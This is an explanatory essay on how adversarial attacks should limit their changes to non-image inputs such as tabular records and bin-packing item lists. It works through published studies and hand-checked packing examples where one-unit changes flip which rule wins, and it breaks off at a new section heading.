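# Meaning-preserving limits on adversarial changes to sequences and tables

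## Why image attacks limit the size of a change, and what the limit stands for

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. The subject grew out of work on image classifiers, which sort pictures into fixed classes such as "cat" or "truck". Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that adding a "hardly perceptible perturbation" to an image could make a neural network misclassify it. They found the perturbation by searching for the change that most increased the network's error, and the same change could fool a second network trained on different images.

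Most of the many papers that followed those first experiments also require the change to be small. Researchers fix a cap in advance, allow the attack any change below it, and assume the right answer stays the same. This is mostly reasonable for photographs, but researchers have often used the same kind of cap when attacking models that work on loan applications, payment histories, packing lists and text. Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, reviewed 53 papers that attack models of tabular data (records with named columns) and found that 34 relied on the same family of distances as the image attacks. Whether that makes sense depends on the cap's purpose in image attacks.

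### The standard formula

The attacker starts from an input x, which the computer stores as an array of numbers, and from its true label y, the right answer whatever the model says. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how far a model with parameters θ is from answering y. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat the attack as a maximisation:

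max L(θ, x + δ, y), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here δ is the perturbation, the change the attacker makes to x. Its norm, ‖δ‖, is a single number for its size, and ε is the largest size the attacker may use. The condition ‖δ‖ ≤ ε is the norm limit. Mądry and colleagues use the set of permitted perturbations to represent the attacker's power. For images, they choose this set to capture how similar two pictures look.

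In practice, the attacker works out whether raising or lowering each number in x would increase the loss. He moves each number a small step in the direction that increases the loss, trims any change that exceeds ε, and repeats. A defender can run the same procedure during training and adjust θ to keep the worst loss low. The usual score is robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack.

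The formula compares the model's answer on x + δ with y, the label of the original input x, without checking whether y is still correct for the altered input. If the perturbation has changed the true label, the formula counts the new correct label as an error and still accepts y. This matters a good deal for data other than images.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) sets out the three common ways to measure δ. If an attacker changes the brightness values of three pixels from (100, 50, 200) to (103, 50, 196), on the usual scale from 0 to 255, the perturbation δ is (3, 0, −4).

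- L0 counts the numbers that changed, which gives 2.
- L2 is ordinary straight-line distance: √(3² + 0² + 4²) = 5.
- L∞ ("L-infinity") is the largest single change, which gives 4.

L2 is the formula ‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p) with p = 2, and L∞ is what the formula approaches as p grows. The choice of norm determines which changes the attacker may make. An L∞ limit of 4 permits (4, 4, 4), which brightens everything slightly, but forbids (0, 0, 50). An L0 limit of 1 permits (0, 0, 50) but forbids (4, 4, 4), because it allows only one value to change.

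The L∞ limit began with an argument about measurement. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, noted that digital images often store only 8 bits per pixel and so discard anything finer than 1/255 of the full range. If every pixel changes by less than that, a classifier should not change its answer, at least when the classes are well separated. They also explained how such small changes can add up in a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and sums the results. If an attacker shifts all n inputs by ε, each in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum moves by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, so shifting each by 1/255 moves the sum by about 12m.

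Researchers soon adopted limits too large to justify by what a sensor can record. The standard limit for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, is 8/255. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, researchers have used 0.3 and 0.4 of the full range. Goodfellow and colleagues themselves used 0.25 on MNIST, but they justified it on the grounds that each pixel means either ink or no ink and that people can still read the altered digits without difficulty.

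### Three jobs for one number

In images, the norm limit preserves the true label, keeps the input valid (something that could exist as an instance of the original problem), and hides the change. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) explain in *Constrained Adaptive Attack* that if the change is small enough, people perceive the image as they did the original and so would put it in the same class. They add that the image also remains meaningful, whereas a large change could leave only noise.

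Adversarial images are easy to keep valid. Besides the distance, Carlini and Wagner impose only one rule, that every pixel stay within its permitted range, and an attacker can satisfy it by clipping any value outside that range. The rule doesn't require pixels to be consistent with one another.

The other two jobs, hiding the change and keeping the label, go together for photographs because a person looking at the picture judges both. That person serves as the oracle, a procedure independent of the attacked model that gives the true label of an altered input. If the person sees no difference, the label has not changed and nobody has grounds for suspicion. The two jobs are then almost the same, so it is natural to use one number for both.

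### Only a proxy, even for images

The distance between two images, as measured by a norm, only approximates how different they look to people. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge this and leave the search for a better measure to future work. Shifting a whole picture by one pixel is hard to notice but produces a large distance in any of the norms. The same is true of a slight rotation, as *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out, while removing a few important edges can change what people see even when the distance is small. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) states that closeness in these norms is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike.

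A limit on the size of a change can allow changes that alter the true label. This is more serious than leaving out some harmless changes, which mainly makes attacks weaker than they could be. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for label-altering changes on MNIST in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. For each of 100 digits, they found the closest image of a different digit, after small rotations and shifts, and moved the first image towards the second by a limited amount. They also altered 50 digits by hand. They showed the results, mixed with untouched digits, to 40 people and counted a label as changed when at least 70% of the viewers agreed on a new one.

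An L0 attack that altered about 26 pixels on average changed the label in 55 of 100 cases. Attacks under an L∞ limit of 0.3 changed it in 21% of cases, and attacks under a limit of 0.4 changed it in 37%. When the team altered images by hand under the 0.4 limit, the label changed for 88% of them.

Robust models did badly on these images. One had a proof that it would keep at least 87% accuracy on the test set under any L∞ change up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered images, its answers matched the original label 96% of the time but the human viewers' answers only 63% of the time. On the handmade images, they matched the viewers' answers 12% of the time. Tramèr and colleagues accept that the proof is correct, but it guarantees that the model's answer will not change, and on many of these images it should have changed. Training for robustness made this worse. Where people had changed their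 answer under the 0.3 limit, an undefended model gave the new answer in 33% of cases, while a model trained to resist changes of that size never did.

In general, we should not expect to have a distance that repairs this. It would have to place every input closer to all inputs with its own label than to any input with a different label. We could then classify a new image perfectly by finding the nearest labelled example and copying its label. Building such a distance is therefore as hard as solving the classification task itself, as Tramèr and colleagues prove.

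Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST, a peculiar dataset, because it was the only one on which models resisted limits as enormous as 0.4. The problem also appears at the ordinary limit of 8/255. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked their best CIFAR-10 model, which kept 74% accuracy, and asked people to label the images that had fooled it. They estimate that roughly 10% of all attacked images no longer fit their original label, so people too would score only about 90%. This shows that a limit which looks safe on most images can fail on a noticeable share. I would not carry the 10% over to other attacks, because the human study was small and the images came from attacks on a robust network, which earlier work they cite found to fool people more easily.

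The idea that the limit serves to hide the change has even weaker support. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) sorts attackers by what they may submit. Some must make an indistinguishable change to an input they did not choose. Others may change it visibly as long as they preserve the content, or may submit anything that looks unsuspicious, anything that carries certain content, or anything at all. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to keep the match watchable, but viewers will tolerate visible changes. A spammer writes the message from scratch, so there is no original to stay close to. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need an indistinguishable change, and as of July 2018 they had found no compelling case. Papers often cited an altered stop sign that a self-driving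 car misreads, but an attacker who wants the car to miss the sign can knock it over.

They grant that subtlety can help an attacker, for instance by delaying discovery. Simonetto and colleagues go further for systems in which staff check cases by hand, citing work with a major bank where a conspicuous record could fail the manual check. So concealment matters in some settings, and how much it matters depends on who is checking.

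### Why the limit fails on other inputs

A loan record might have columns for age, income, employment status and several kinds of debt. In *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022) observe that the numbers in an image all represent pixel colour, whereas one column of a record may hold a salary and the next an age or a marital status. A single ε therefore has no common unit across the columns. Rescaling every column to run from 0 to 1 provides one, but it doesn't make equal numerical changes equally small to a lender. If ages run from 0 to 100 and incomes from 0 to 200,000, an L∞ limit of 0.05 permits a change of five years in age or 10,000 in income.

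Many columns also hold discrete values, such as employment status, that cannot change by a small amount. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of a switch from "employed" to "unemployed", which has an L0 size of 1 but may turn a good loan into one that the lender rightly refuses. Software commonly stores each value in such a column as a row of zeros with a single 1 marking the category. Every switch between two categories then has the same L2 size, √2, whether or not it matters, and a small step along the gradient produces fractions that don't represent any category.

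A norm applied number by number does not measure whether a change breaks the relationships between columns in a table or alters what a sequence means. A total-debt column, for example, has to equal the sum of the separate debts, whereas pixels can vary independently. Reordering the same entries in a sequence can change the right answer, and substituting one word in a sentence can reverse its meaning.

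People do not perceive records the way they perceive pictures. Kireev and colleagues ask whether it is imperceptible to raise a payment from $200 to $201, or to change the sending device from an Android phone to an iPhone, and neither question has a clear answer. The oracle, which determines the true label, is also different. Whether a borrower will repay or a payment is fraudulent is a fact about the world that a reader cannot see from the row. Two records can look alike to everyone and still have different true labels, so one number limiting the size of a change is not enough for records, though it is for images.

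### Four requirements

Without that link, the conditions that the norm limit bundled together need separate statements, and a further one joins them.

The first condition is validity, which means the altered input could exist as an instance of its original problem. A record whose debts do not add up to their stated total is invalid. The second condition is that the true label stays the same. If a change makes an applicant unemployed, the record is still valid, but the correct label may be different. A perturbation that meets both conditions is semantics-preserving.

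An input is plausible if a knowledgeable person would take it for an ordinary one. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe a reported income that fits badly with the applicant's declared expenses. Such a record can exist, and the applicant may be no riskier than before, but a loan officer would question it. Finally, attacker capability covers which parts of the input the attacker can actually change, and how difficult or expensive those changes are. A one-year change in date of birth may meet every other requirement and still be one the applicant cannot make.

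Researchers have given these very uneven attention. Of the 53 papers in the review by Dyrmishi and colleagues, 44 addressed feasibility, which covers both validity and which columns an attacker can change. Only 11 addressed plausibility, and 6 addressed whether the true label stayed the same.

Kireev and colleagues do not see the last figure as a fault, and they deliberately drop the requirement that the label stay the same. They argue that if an attacker reaches his goal with a feasible record and within his budget, the threat is real, and excluding the record because its true label changed would only hide it. They would limit the attacker by cost, such as the money he must spend, rather than by similarity. This is a persuasive account of what a bank should worry about, but it does not settle whether the model made a mistake. If an applicant pays off a debt and becomes a safer borrower,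 a model that now approves the loan is right, but an evaluation that still uses the old label will report a successful attack. Counting the model's errors therefore requires the new true label.

### Feature space and problem space

The requirements concern real things, such as an applicant or a program, while the standard formula operates on arrays of numbers. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) formalized this difference in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*. The problem space Z contains the objects themselves, and the feature space X contains the lists of numbers that the model receives. A feature mapping φ turns an object z into its list, x = φ(z).

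For example, a software classifier may reduce each program to a row of zeros and ones that records which of many listed components are present. Different programs can produce the same row, and some rows correspond to no working program. Solving the standard formula gives an attacker a row, x + δ, but not a way to build a program that produces it. Pierazzi and colleagues call this the inverse feature-mapping problem. It mostly doesn't arise with images, because an attacker can set any pixel independently.

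Real changes also cause other changes. A component added to a program may need further components to work, so the new program has the features x + δ + η, where η is what Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. Likewise, a loan applicant who takes a second job to raise her income also changes her working hours and her tax. The attacker did not choose η for its effect on the model, and η can raise or lower the model's score.

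Two theorems connect attacks on real objects with attacks in feature space. An attack on real objects can exist only if one exists in feature space under the constraints that the real objects impose. The converse holds if the attacker can also realise every permitted feature change exactly, as with pixels. A successful attack on rows of numbers may therefore be impossible to carry out in practice. A failed attack is reassuring only if the permitted set included every feature change that real changes can produce, which an arbitrary norm limit does not guarantee.

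Pierazzi and colleagues ask anyone who designs an attack on real objects to state four constraints:

- Available transformations are the additions, removals and edits that the attacker can make.
- Preserved semantics covers whatever about the object must stay the same, such as what a program does.
- Plausibility means that the object looks realistic to a person who inspects it, which usually takes human judges to establish.
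- Robustness to preprocessing means that routine steps before the model, such as image compression, leave the altered object as it is.

These four constraints overlap with the four requirements above but don't match them one for one. Available transformations correspond to attacker capability, but don't account for the effort or expense of each change. Preserved semantics is closest to the requirement that the true label stay unchanged. Robustness to preprocessing matches none of the requirements, but it can matter for records. For example, if a bank rounds incomes to the nearest hundred, a change of one euro will usually vanish before the model receives it. Pierazzi and colleagues also use "valid" more broadly, for a series of changes that satisfies all four constraints.

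Their definition of preserved semantics does not require the old and new programs to behave identically on every input, because no general procedure can decide whether two programs do. If one could, it could also decide whether any program P eventually stops. It would compare a program that runs P and then prints 1 with a program that prints 1 straight away, and these two are equivalent exactly when P stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it stops.

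The framework therefore relies on a suite of automated tests, Υ. Two objects count as equivalent with respect to Υ if they give the same result on every test in it. This makes equivalence checkable, but only relative to the suite, so a change can pass a thin suite and fail a more thorough one. The undecidability result rules out a procedure that works for all programs, but not a proof in a particular case. Pierazzi and colleagues also allow for semantics preserved by construction, where the way of making the change guarantees that the semantics stay the same. When the instance is itself a mathematical object, such as a list of item sizes, we can sometimes check more directly by computing the right answer again for the altered list.

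## Bin packing: item sizes change by one unit and order stays fixed

Bin packing is the problem of fitting items of different sizes into as few bins as possible, where all bins have the same capacity. In the online version, the packer has to place the items in the order they arrive and cannot move them afterwards. An instance is therefore an ordered list of sizes, such as 99, 100, 20, 51, 30, together with the bin capacity.

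Hart, Renau and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Deep-Learning Algorithm-Selection Models by Evolving Adversarial Instances*, attacked neural networks that read a list of item sizes and predict which of two simple packing rules will do better on it. The attack may raise or lower each size by one unit but may not reorder the items. One unit is the smallest possible change because sizes are whole numbers, yet the alterations often changed which rule was better. Hart and colleagues detected this by rerunning both rules on every altered list.

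### First-fit, best-fit and the score that decides between them

First-fit puts each item into the earliest-opened bin with enough room. Best-fit puts it into the bin where it will leave the least space. Both open a new bin only when the item fits in no open bin. Neither always finds the best packing, but *Optimal analysis of Best Fit bin packing* proves that best-fit never needs more than 1.7 times the smallest possible number of bins. Alissa, Sim and Hart (2022) cite the same ratio for first-fit in *Automated Algorithm Selection*.

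The two rules can use equally many bins and still pack them differently, so researchers commonly compare them by a finer measure, the Falkenauer score:

score = (1/b) · Σ (fillᵢ / C)²

Here b is the number of bins used, fillᵢ is the total size of the items in bin i, and C is the capacity. A packing in which every bin is full scores 1. Because of the square, a packing scores higher when its empty space is concentrated in a few bins. With a capacity of 150, two bins filled to 150 and 50 score about 0.56, while two bins filled to 100 each hold the same total but score about 0.44. The list's true label is the name of the rule with the higher score.

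### How one unit can reverse the result

Suppose the capacity is 150 and the list is 99, 100, 20, 51, 30. The first two items cannot share a bin, so both rules put them into separate bins, with 51 and 50 units left. Best-fit puts the 20 with the 100, where it leaves 30 units rather than 31, and the last two items then fill both bins exactly. First-fit puts the 20 with the 99, because that bin came first. Neither bin then has room for the 51, so first-fit opens a third.

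Moving one unit from the 51 to the 30 changes the list to 99, 100, 20, 50, 31. The total is still 300 and no item has changed by more than 1, but the result is reversed. First-fit again puts the 20 with the 99, but now the 50 fits exactly beside the 100 and the 31 fills the first bin. Best-fit again puts the 20 with the 100, which leaves 30 units in that bin, one too few for the 31.

| List | Best-fit's bins | Score | First-fit's bins | Score |
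|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99, 100, 20, 51, 30 | 99+51, 100+20+30 | 1.00 | 99+20+30, 100, 51 | 0.52 |
| 99, 100, 20, 50, 31 | 99+50, 100+20, 31 | 0.56 | 99+20+31, 100+50 | 1.00 |

Two bins are enough for these items, and both rules use at most 1.7 times the minimum number of bins, so neither can use more than three. The attacker's change moves best-fit from an optimal two bins to the worst case of three, and first-fit from three to two.

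Both rules place an item by checking whether its size exceeds the space left in a bin, so a one-unit change in size can reverse the result. That changes the space left in the bins for every later item. In the linear model of Goodfellow and colleagues, by contrast, small changes have to add up to produce a large effect.

Measuring the sizes more finely would not help. Best-fit wins on 99.9, 100, 20, 50.1, 30, and first-fit wins on 99.9, 100, 20, 50, 30.1. The same construction works with any smaller fraction in place of the 0.1, so no norm limit above zero keeps the winner the same on every list.

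Shrinking an item can make a packing worse. *On the Monotonicity of Certain Bin Packing Algorithms* (Murgolo, 1984) gives a list of twelve items that best-fit packs into three bins. If one item shrinks from 0.3201 to 0.32 of a bin's capacity, best-fit needs four. The smaller item goes into a gap that would otherwise have held four little ones, and the last item on the list no longer fits in the first three bins. Murgolo built the example for a version of best-fit that first sorts the items from large to small, but the list is already in that order, so plain best-fit gives the same result. Researchers already knew that first-fit has this defect too. A small change in item sizes therefore doesn't guarantee that a packing rule will perform about as well as before.

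### A network that predicts the winner

Hart and colleagues attacked networks from earlier work by the same group, in which Alissa and colleagues used a recurrent network. This kind of network reads the list one size at a time and updates a set of internal numbers at each step. The type attacked was a gated recurrent unit, in which two "gates" control how much earlier information the network keeps. After the last item, the network turns its internal numbers into a probability for each rule and picks the rule with the higher probability.

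The network has the complete list of items before packing begins. Alissa and colleagues make clear that the items form a known batch and only their order is fixed, although Hart and colleagues describe them as unknown until they arrive.

The order of the items carries much of the information. In the 2022 study, Alissa and colleagues trained a gated recurrent network and several ordinary classifiers to choose among four packing rules. The ordinary classifiers used ten summary figures, such as the average size and the share of large items. On lists of 120 items, the best of them chose correctly 58.6% of the time, and the network did so 91.9% of the time.

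In *Algorithm Selection Using Deep Learning Without Feature Extraction*, Alissa, Sim and Hart (2019) drew item sizes at random between 20 and 100, then used an evolutionary search to rearrange them until a chosen rule beat the three others. They kept only the lists for which the search succeeded. Hart and colleagues took the lists on which best-fit or first-fit wins and formed two sets of 2,000, one with 120 items per list and one with 250. Each rule wins on half the lists in each set, and all bins have a capacity of 150. The network trained on the shorter lists classified 93.5% of 400 test lists correctly, and the one trained on the longer lists 95.5%.

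### The attack, step by step

The attack adds a mask to the original list. A mask has one number for each item, and each number is −1, 0 or +1. In the example above, the mask is (0, 0, 0, −1, +1). The attack applies a mask only once, always to the original list, so changes cannot build up.

This is an L∞ limit of 1. Item sizes range from 20 to 100, so one unit is 0.0125 of the range. The usual limit for small colour photographs, 8/255, is about 0.031 of the brightness range. The bin-packing limit is less than half as large relative to the range of possible values.

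If a change would take an item below 20 or above 100, the attack clips it back to the boundary. This keeps the altered lists within the range of sizes the network trained on. Unlike pixel clipping, it is not needed to keep the input valid, since a bin of capacity 150 can hold an item of size 19 or 101.

To find a good mask, Hart and colleagues use an evolutionary search, which needs only the network's output and no knowledge of its inner workings:

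1. The search begins with 50 masks of zeros. It then redraws some entries at random from −1, 0 and +1, with a probability of either 0.05 or 0.3 for each entry.
2. It applies each mask to the original list, runs both packing rules on the result and notes which one wins.
3. It asks the network for its two probabilities and scores the mask by its fitness, the probability of the wrong rule minus the probability of the right one.
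4. To choose parents, it repeatedly draws two masks and keeps the fitter. It usually joins the front of one parent to the back of another, and it redraws a few entries.
5. The 50 new masks replace the old ones, and the search repeats from the second step for 500 generations.

Fitness runs from −1 to 1, and any positive value means the network is wrong about the altered list. Suppose the network gives best-fit a probability of 0.9 on the altered list 99, 100, 20, 50, 31. First-fit wins on that list, so the fitness is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

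Hart and colleagues never let the search reorder items. They regard order as an important characteristic of an instance, because the same sizes in another order can produce a different packing and favour the other rule. They argue that reordering would create a very different instance and defeat the purpose of testing small changes. But changing sizes by one unit can also produce a different packing and favour the other rule. Some reorderings are also equivalent to size changes that the mask allows. For example, swapping a 51 with a neighbouring 52 is the same as adding 1 to the first and subtracting 1 from the second. Banning reordering is a reasonable way to keep the experiment simple, but it does not separate changes that preserve the winner from changes that don't. Other researchers have attacked packing models by reordering items alone.

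### Running both rules as an oracle

The true label is the rule with the higher score, so an oracle can find it by running both rules and comparing their scores. Both rules are deterministic, so the oracle always gives the same answer for the same list. For some other problems, an attacker can prove in advance that a change preserves the right answer, but here the attacker must run the oracle on each altered list.

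It is useful when the winner changes. The standard way of scoring an attack keeps the original label. The table shows where this gives the wrong result, assuming the network was right about the original list.

| Winner on the altered list | Network's answer | Score with the old label | Score after running both rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as before | Same as before | Right | Right |
| Same as before | Changed | Wrong | Wrong |
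| Changed | Same as before | Right | Wrong |
| Changed | Changed | Wrong | Right |

The second and third rows show Hart and colleagues' two types of misclassification. In the second row, the network's prediction changes even though the winner is the same. In the third, the winner changes but the prediction doesn't, as happened with the provably robust digit classifier of Tramèr and colleagues when the digit itself changed. An evaluation that kept the old label would count the third row as correct. It would also report a successful attack in the fourth row, where the prediction correctly changed with the winner.

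The check does not cover ties. If the attacker lowers the 51 in the first example to 50 and leaves the 30 alone, both rules fill one bin to 149 and the other to 150. Neither rule does better, so the altered list has no true label. Hart and colleagues' pseudocode does not handle this case. Exact ties may be rare on lists of 120 items, but near-ties matter too, because choosing the wrong one of two almost equal packings makes almost no difference to the result.

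Anyone who has the whole list can run both rules and keep the better packing, so a network that predicts the winner saves very little time when there are only two fast rules. The case is more useful as an experiment, because researchers can use the oracle to find the correct answer for as many altered lists as they like.

### How many lists the attack defeated

Before searching, Hart and colleagues removed the few lists that the networks already got wrong, which left 1,984 shorter lists and 1,954 longer ones. They then tried 500 random masks on each remaining list and called it "fragile" if at least one mask made the network give a wrong answer. By this test, 875 of the shorter lists but only 51 of the longer ones were not fragile.

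They ran the evolutionary search ten times per list, using only the lists that random masks had not caused the network to misclassify. When the search started from the more heavily altered masks, it found at least one misclassified variant for 293 of the 875 shorter lists (33%) and 29 of the 51 longer ones (57%). The abstract gives the second figure as "up to 56% of the original instances", which is easy to misread because the percentage covers only those 51 lists. When the lists that random masks had already caused to be misclassified are included, some mask misled the network on about 71% of all the shorter lists it had originally classified correctly, and on about 99% of the longer ones. The network for the longer lists had the higher test accuracy but was much easier to mislead.

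The label "fragile" also needs care because it does not measure how often a random change misleads the network. A list is called fragile if at least one of 500 random masks succeeds, so even if each mask had only a 0.2% chance of success, the list would get the label about 63% of the time. The frequency matters because Hart and colleagues are concerned that a selector will be given many lists very similar to its training data and ought to handle them. They do not name an attacker who would profit from a bad packing. They call a list "robust" if the evolutionary search failed, but each run tries only about 25,000 of the roughly 10⁵⁷ possible masks for 120 items, so a failed search does not prove that no successful mask exists.

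For each list that the search defeated, they also recorded whether the misclassified variants still had the original winner:

| Items per list | Chance of redrawing an entry at the start | Lists defeated | All variants kept the winner | All variants had a new winner | Some of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0.3 | 293 of 875 | 27% | 61% | 12% |
| 120 | 0.05 | 251 of 875 | 39% | 54% | 7% |
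| 250 | 0.3 | 29 of 51 | 34% | 45% | 21% |
| 250 | 0.05 | 29 of 51 | 41% | 41% | 18% |

In the first row, 61% of the defeated lists had a new winner in every misclassified variant. These were errors on valid inputs, but the changes that produced them were not semantics-preserving. Only 27% of the defeated lists kept their true label in every misclassified variant, as image attacks assume. In every setting, at least 59% of the defeated lists had at least one misclassified variant with a new winner.

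These percentages count original lists, so they do not give the share of altered lists with a new winner. One original could have many variants, and the search found nearly 26 million different misclassified variants of the 293 shorter lists. The table also leaves out the fragile lists, and Hart and colleagues do not report how often the winner changed for those. This is a large omission because most of the successful attacks were on fragile lists.

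Among the shorter lists, random masks broke about 90% of those on which first-fit wins but only about 21% of those on which best-fit wins. One possible reason is that orders favouring first-fit are less common, so a random change more easily spoils them. When Alissa and colleagues shuffled 1,370 published packing problems in 2019, best-fit won on 926 and first-fit on 381. But this cannot fully explain the fragility, since random masks broke nearly all of the longer lists, whichever rule won.

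In some runs, the network switched in a single step from giving the right rule a probability near 1 to giving the wrong one a probability near 1, and sometimes back again. This puzzled Hart and colleagues, who leave the cause to further work. A change of winner may also explain this. If a new mask changes the winner while the network's probabilities stay the same, the fitness jumps from nearly −1 to nearly 1. Separating the runs by type of misclassification would test this explanation.

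### Whether the altered lists still resemble the training lists

Hart and colleagues come closest to requiring plausibility when they want the altered lists to stay "in distribution", or look like the lists on which the network trained. Part of their argument concerns total size. For the shorter lists, a typical successful mask changed 92 of the 120 items, but the increases and decreases nearly cancelled, and the total rose by only 4. They conclude that the smallest possible number of bins probably changed very little. This is convincing, since even raising all 120 items by 1 adds less than one bin's worth. But the total has little bearing on the true label, which depends on how two imperfect rules perform. In the five-item example, the changes reverse the winner without altering the total.

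Hart and colleagues also compared the sizes in many pairs of original and altered lists with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard check of whether two samples could come from the same distribution. For every size t, the test computes the share of items no larger than t in each list. Its statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. If the gap is big enough, the test rejects the hypothesis that the distributions are the same. They report that the test never rejected it.

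The test would have passed almost any list under almost any mask, so its failure to reject is little evidence that the altered lists are ordinary. For two lists of n items, rejection at the 5% level requires the fractions of items at or below some size t to differ by roughly 1.36 × √(2/n). When n is 120, that is about 0.175, or 22 items. When sizes change by at most one unit, only items of size t + 1 can drop to t or below, and only items of size t can rise above it. At least 22 items would therefore have to share a single size and nearly all move in the same direction. With 120 items spread over the 81 sizes from 20 to 100, there are on average one or two items of each size. With 250 items, the gap has to be about 0.12, or 31 items, and the average is about three per size.

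The papers describe the distribution of item sizes inconsistently. Hart and colleagues call it normal when they introduce the data, and later call the same sizes both uniform and normal in one sentence. Both earlier papers by Alissa and colleagues list these two datasets as uniform, with every size equally likely, and use a bell-shaped distribution for two others. The objection to the test holds either way, since a normal curve wide enough to cover the range would also put far fewer than 22 items at one size.

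A more basic weakness is that the test ignores order. Shuffling a list completely would leave the gap at exactly zero. Alissa and colleagues created these lists by arranging the order until one rule beat the rest, so order is where an altered list might stop resembling the training data. It would be better to compare the margin between the rules. If the two rules score almost the same on an altered list, it differs from lists selected for having a clear winner, and the network's mistake is less serious. Hart and colleagues report how confident the network was in its wrong answers, but not how far apart the two packings were. The margin also affects whether a selector is worth having. In 2022, Alissa and colleagues built fourteen further datasets with increasingly large differences between the rules and found a threshold below which choosing a rule for each list might be unnecessary.

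### Limiting the shift of the whole size distribution

An attacker can build the limit into the search instead of checking the distribution afterwards. *RAISE* (Liu, Figalli and colleagues, 2026) does this for a related task, in which a language model writes new packing rules as short programs and an evolutionary search keeps the rules that pack best. These rules tend to do well on the lists used to develop them but badly on others. Every five generations, RAISE therefore searches for a list that the current best rule packs badly and adds it to the set used to evaluate all the rules.

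The search for bad lists works on distributions of sizes. It describes a candidate distribution by 18 numbers, which mix nine basic shapes (mostly small items, mostly large items, two separate clusters and so on), adjust those shapes and vary the length of the list by up to 10%. It then finds the nearest training example b and measures the distance d from b to the candidate p as the average absolute difference between their entries. If d exceeds the limit ε, it pulls the candidate straight back towards b:

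p′ = b + (ε/d) · (p − b)

For example, if ε is 0.002 and the distance is 0.008, a quarter of the shift remains. Finally, the search draws a new list of items from p′ and runs the current best rule on it.

The mask ties every item to its original size and position, whereas RAISE keeps only the overall mix of sizes, so the items in a new list have no counterparts in the original and their order is new. Liu and colleagues are testing a packing rule, and they measure its waste directly on each new list as the number of bins it uses beyond a simple lower bound, divided by that bound. They can let the list change much more freely because they don't rely on an earlier answer still being correct.

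The adversarial lists seem to help. Liu and colleagues developed their rules on five lists of 5,000 items and tested them on 60 datasets with other size distributions. Average waste was 1.95% with the full method and 3.60% without the adversarial search. Plain best-fit, which needs no training, averages about 2.1% in their results. Much of the improvement therefore only brings the automatically designed rules back to best-fit's level.

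It is harder to tell how much the limit itself contributes. Waste rose only to 2.01% when Liu and colleagues removed what they call the distribution constraint, but to 5.96% when they removed the step that maps candidates back to within ε. They describe both experiments as removing the projection that keeps candidates close to the training lists, and do not explain why the results differ so much. The limit hardly matters by the first figure but is the most important part of the method by the second. Some searches for difficult instances do not require closeness at all. The search in *Hard Instances on Demand* (Fravel, Koutecký and Tsitsei, 2026) may choose any instance of a given size that slows a solver down.

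A limit like the one in RAISE would not make Hart and colleagues' attack semantics-preserving. It could guarantee that an altered list has nearly the same mix of sizes as the original, but one-unit masks already come close to doing that. Two lists with exactly the same sizes can have different winners, so even with an ε of zero the true label could change, and an attacker would still have to run both rules to find it.

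## Packing from a conveyor: items stay the same and their order changes

Hart and colleagues let item sizes change by one unit and kept the order fixed. On a warehouse conveyor, the box sizes are usually fixed but their order is hard to predict. In *Adjustable Robust Reinforcement Learning for Online 3D Bin Packing*, Pan, Chen and Lin (2023) attacked packing programs by changing only that order.

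In online 3D bin packing, a robot takes boxes from a conveyor one at a time and stacks them in a container. The boxes may not overlap or stick out of the container, and each needs enough support from below. As in one dimension, the packer must place items in the order they arrive, without knowing all the items still to come. Pan and colleagues fill one container per run. A run ends when the packer cannot place the next box, and the score is the share of the container's volume that has been filled.

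The score comes from packing the altered sequence in a simulation, much as Liu and colleagues measured waste on each new list, so there is no true label that an attack could make out of date. An evaluator still needs to check whether the altered sequence is a fair version of the original and whether a low score is due to the packer.

### Why the attack leaves the numbers alone

The best packing programs are trained by reinforcement learning, in which they try placements over many simulated runs and adjust towards those that led to a fuller container. Attacks on systems trained this way often add a little continuous noise, under a norm limit, to the numbers the system observes. In packing, those numbers describe the boxes already in the container and the next ones on the conveyor. Pan and colleagues argue that such noise mostly doesn't suit packing. Shifting the recorded position of a packed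 box may produce a record in which two boxes overlap or one hangs in the air. Noise in the sizes may also match no real disturbance. In their main experiments every side is a whole number from 1 to 5, so no box could have a side of 3.2.

Some numerical noise is realistic, because a camera that measures boxes makes small errors. These errors don't change the box, so to test their effect properly, a simulator would have to let the packer choose a place using the measured size and then put the box there at its true size.

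Reordering avoids these difficulties. The conveyor order is random anyway, so any order of real boxes is a valid sequence. Reordering can also make the packing much worse, even in the one-dimensional problem with bins of capacity 150. Best-fit packed the list 99, 100, 20, 51, 30 into two bins and first-fit needed three. If the first two items are swapped, both rules need only two bins, because they put the 20 and the 30 with the 100 and the 51 with the 99. If the items are sorted from small to large, both rules need three bins, because the three small items share one bin and the two large ones then need a bin each.

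| Order of the same five items | Best-fit's bins | First-fit's bins |
|---|---|---|
| 99, 100, 20, 51, 30 | 2 | 3 |
| 100, 99, 20, 51, 30 | 2 | 2 |
| 20, 30, 51, 99, 100 | 3 | 3 |

### An attacker that picks the next box

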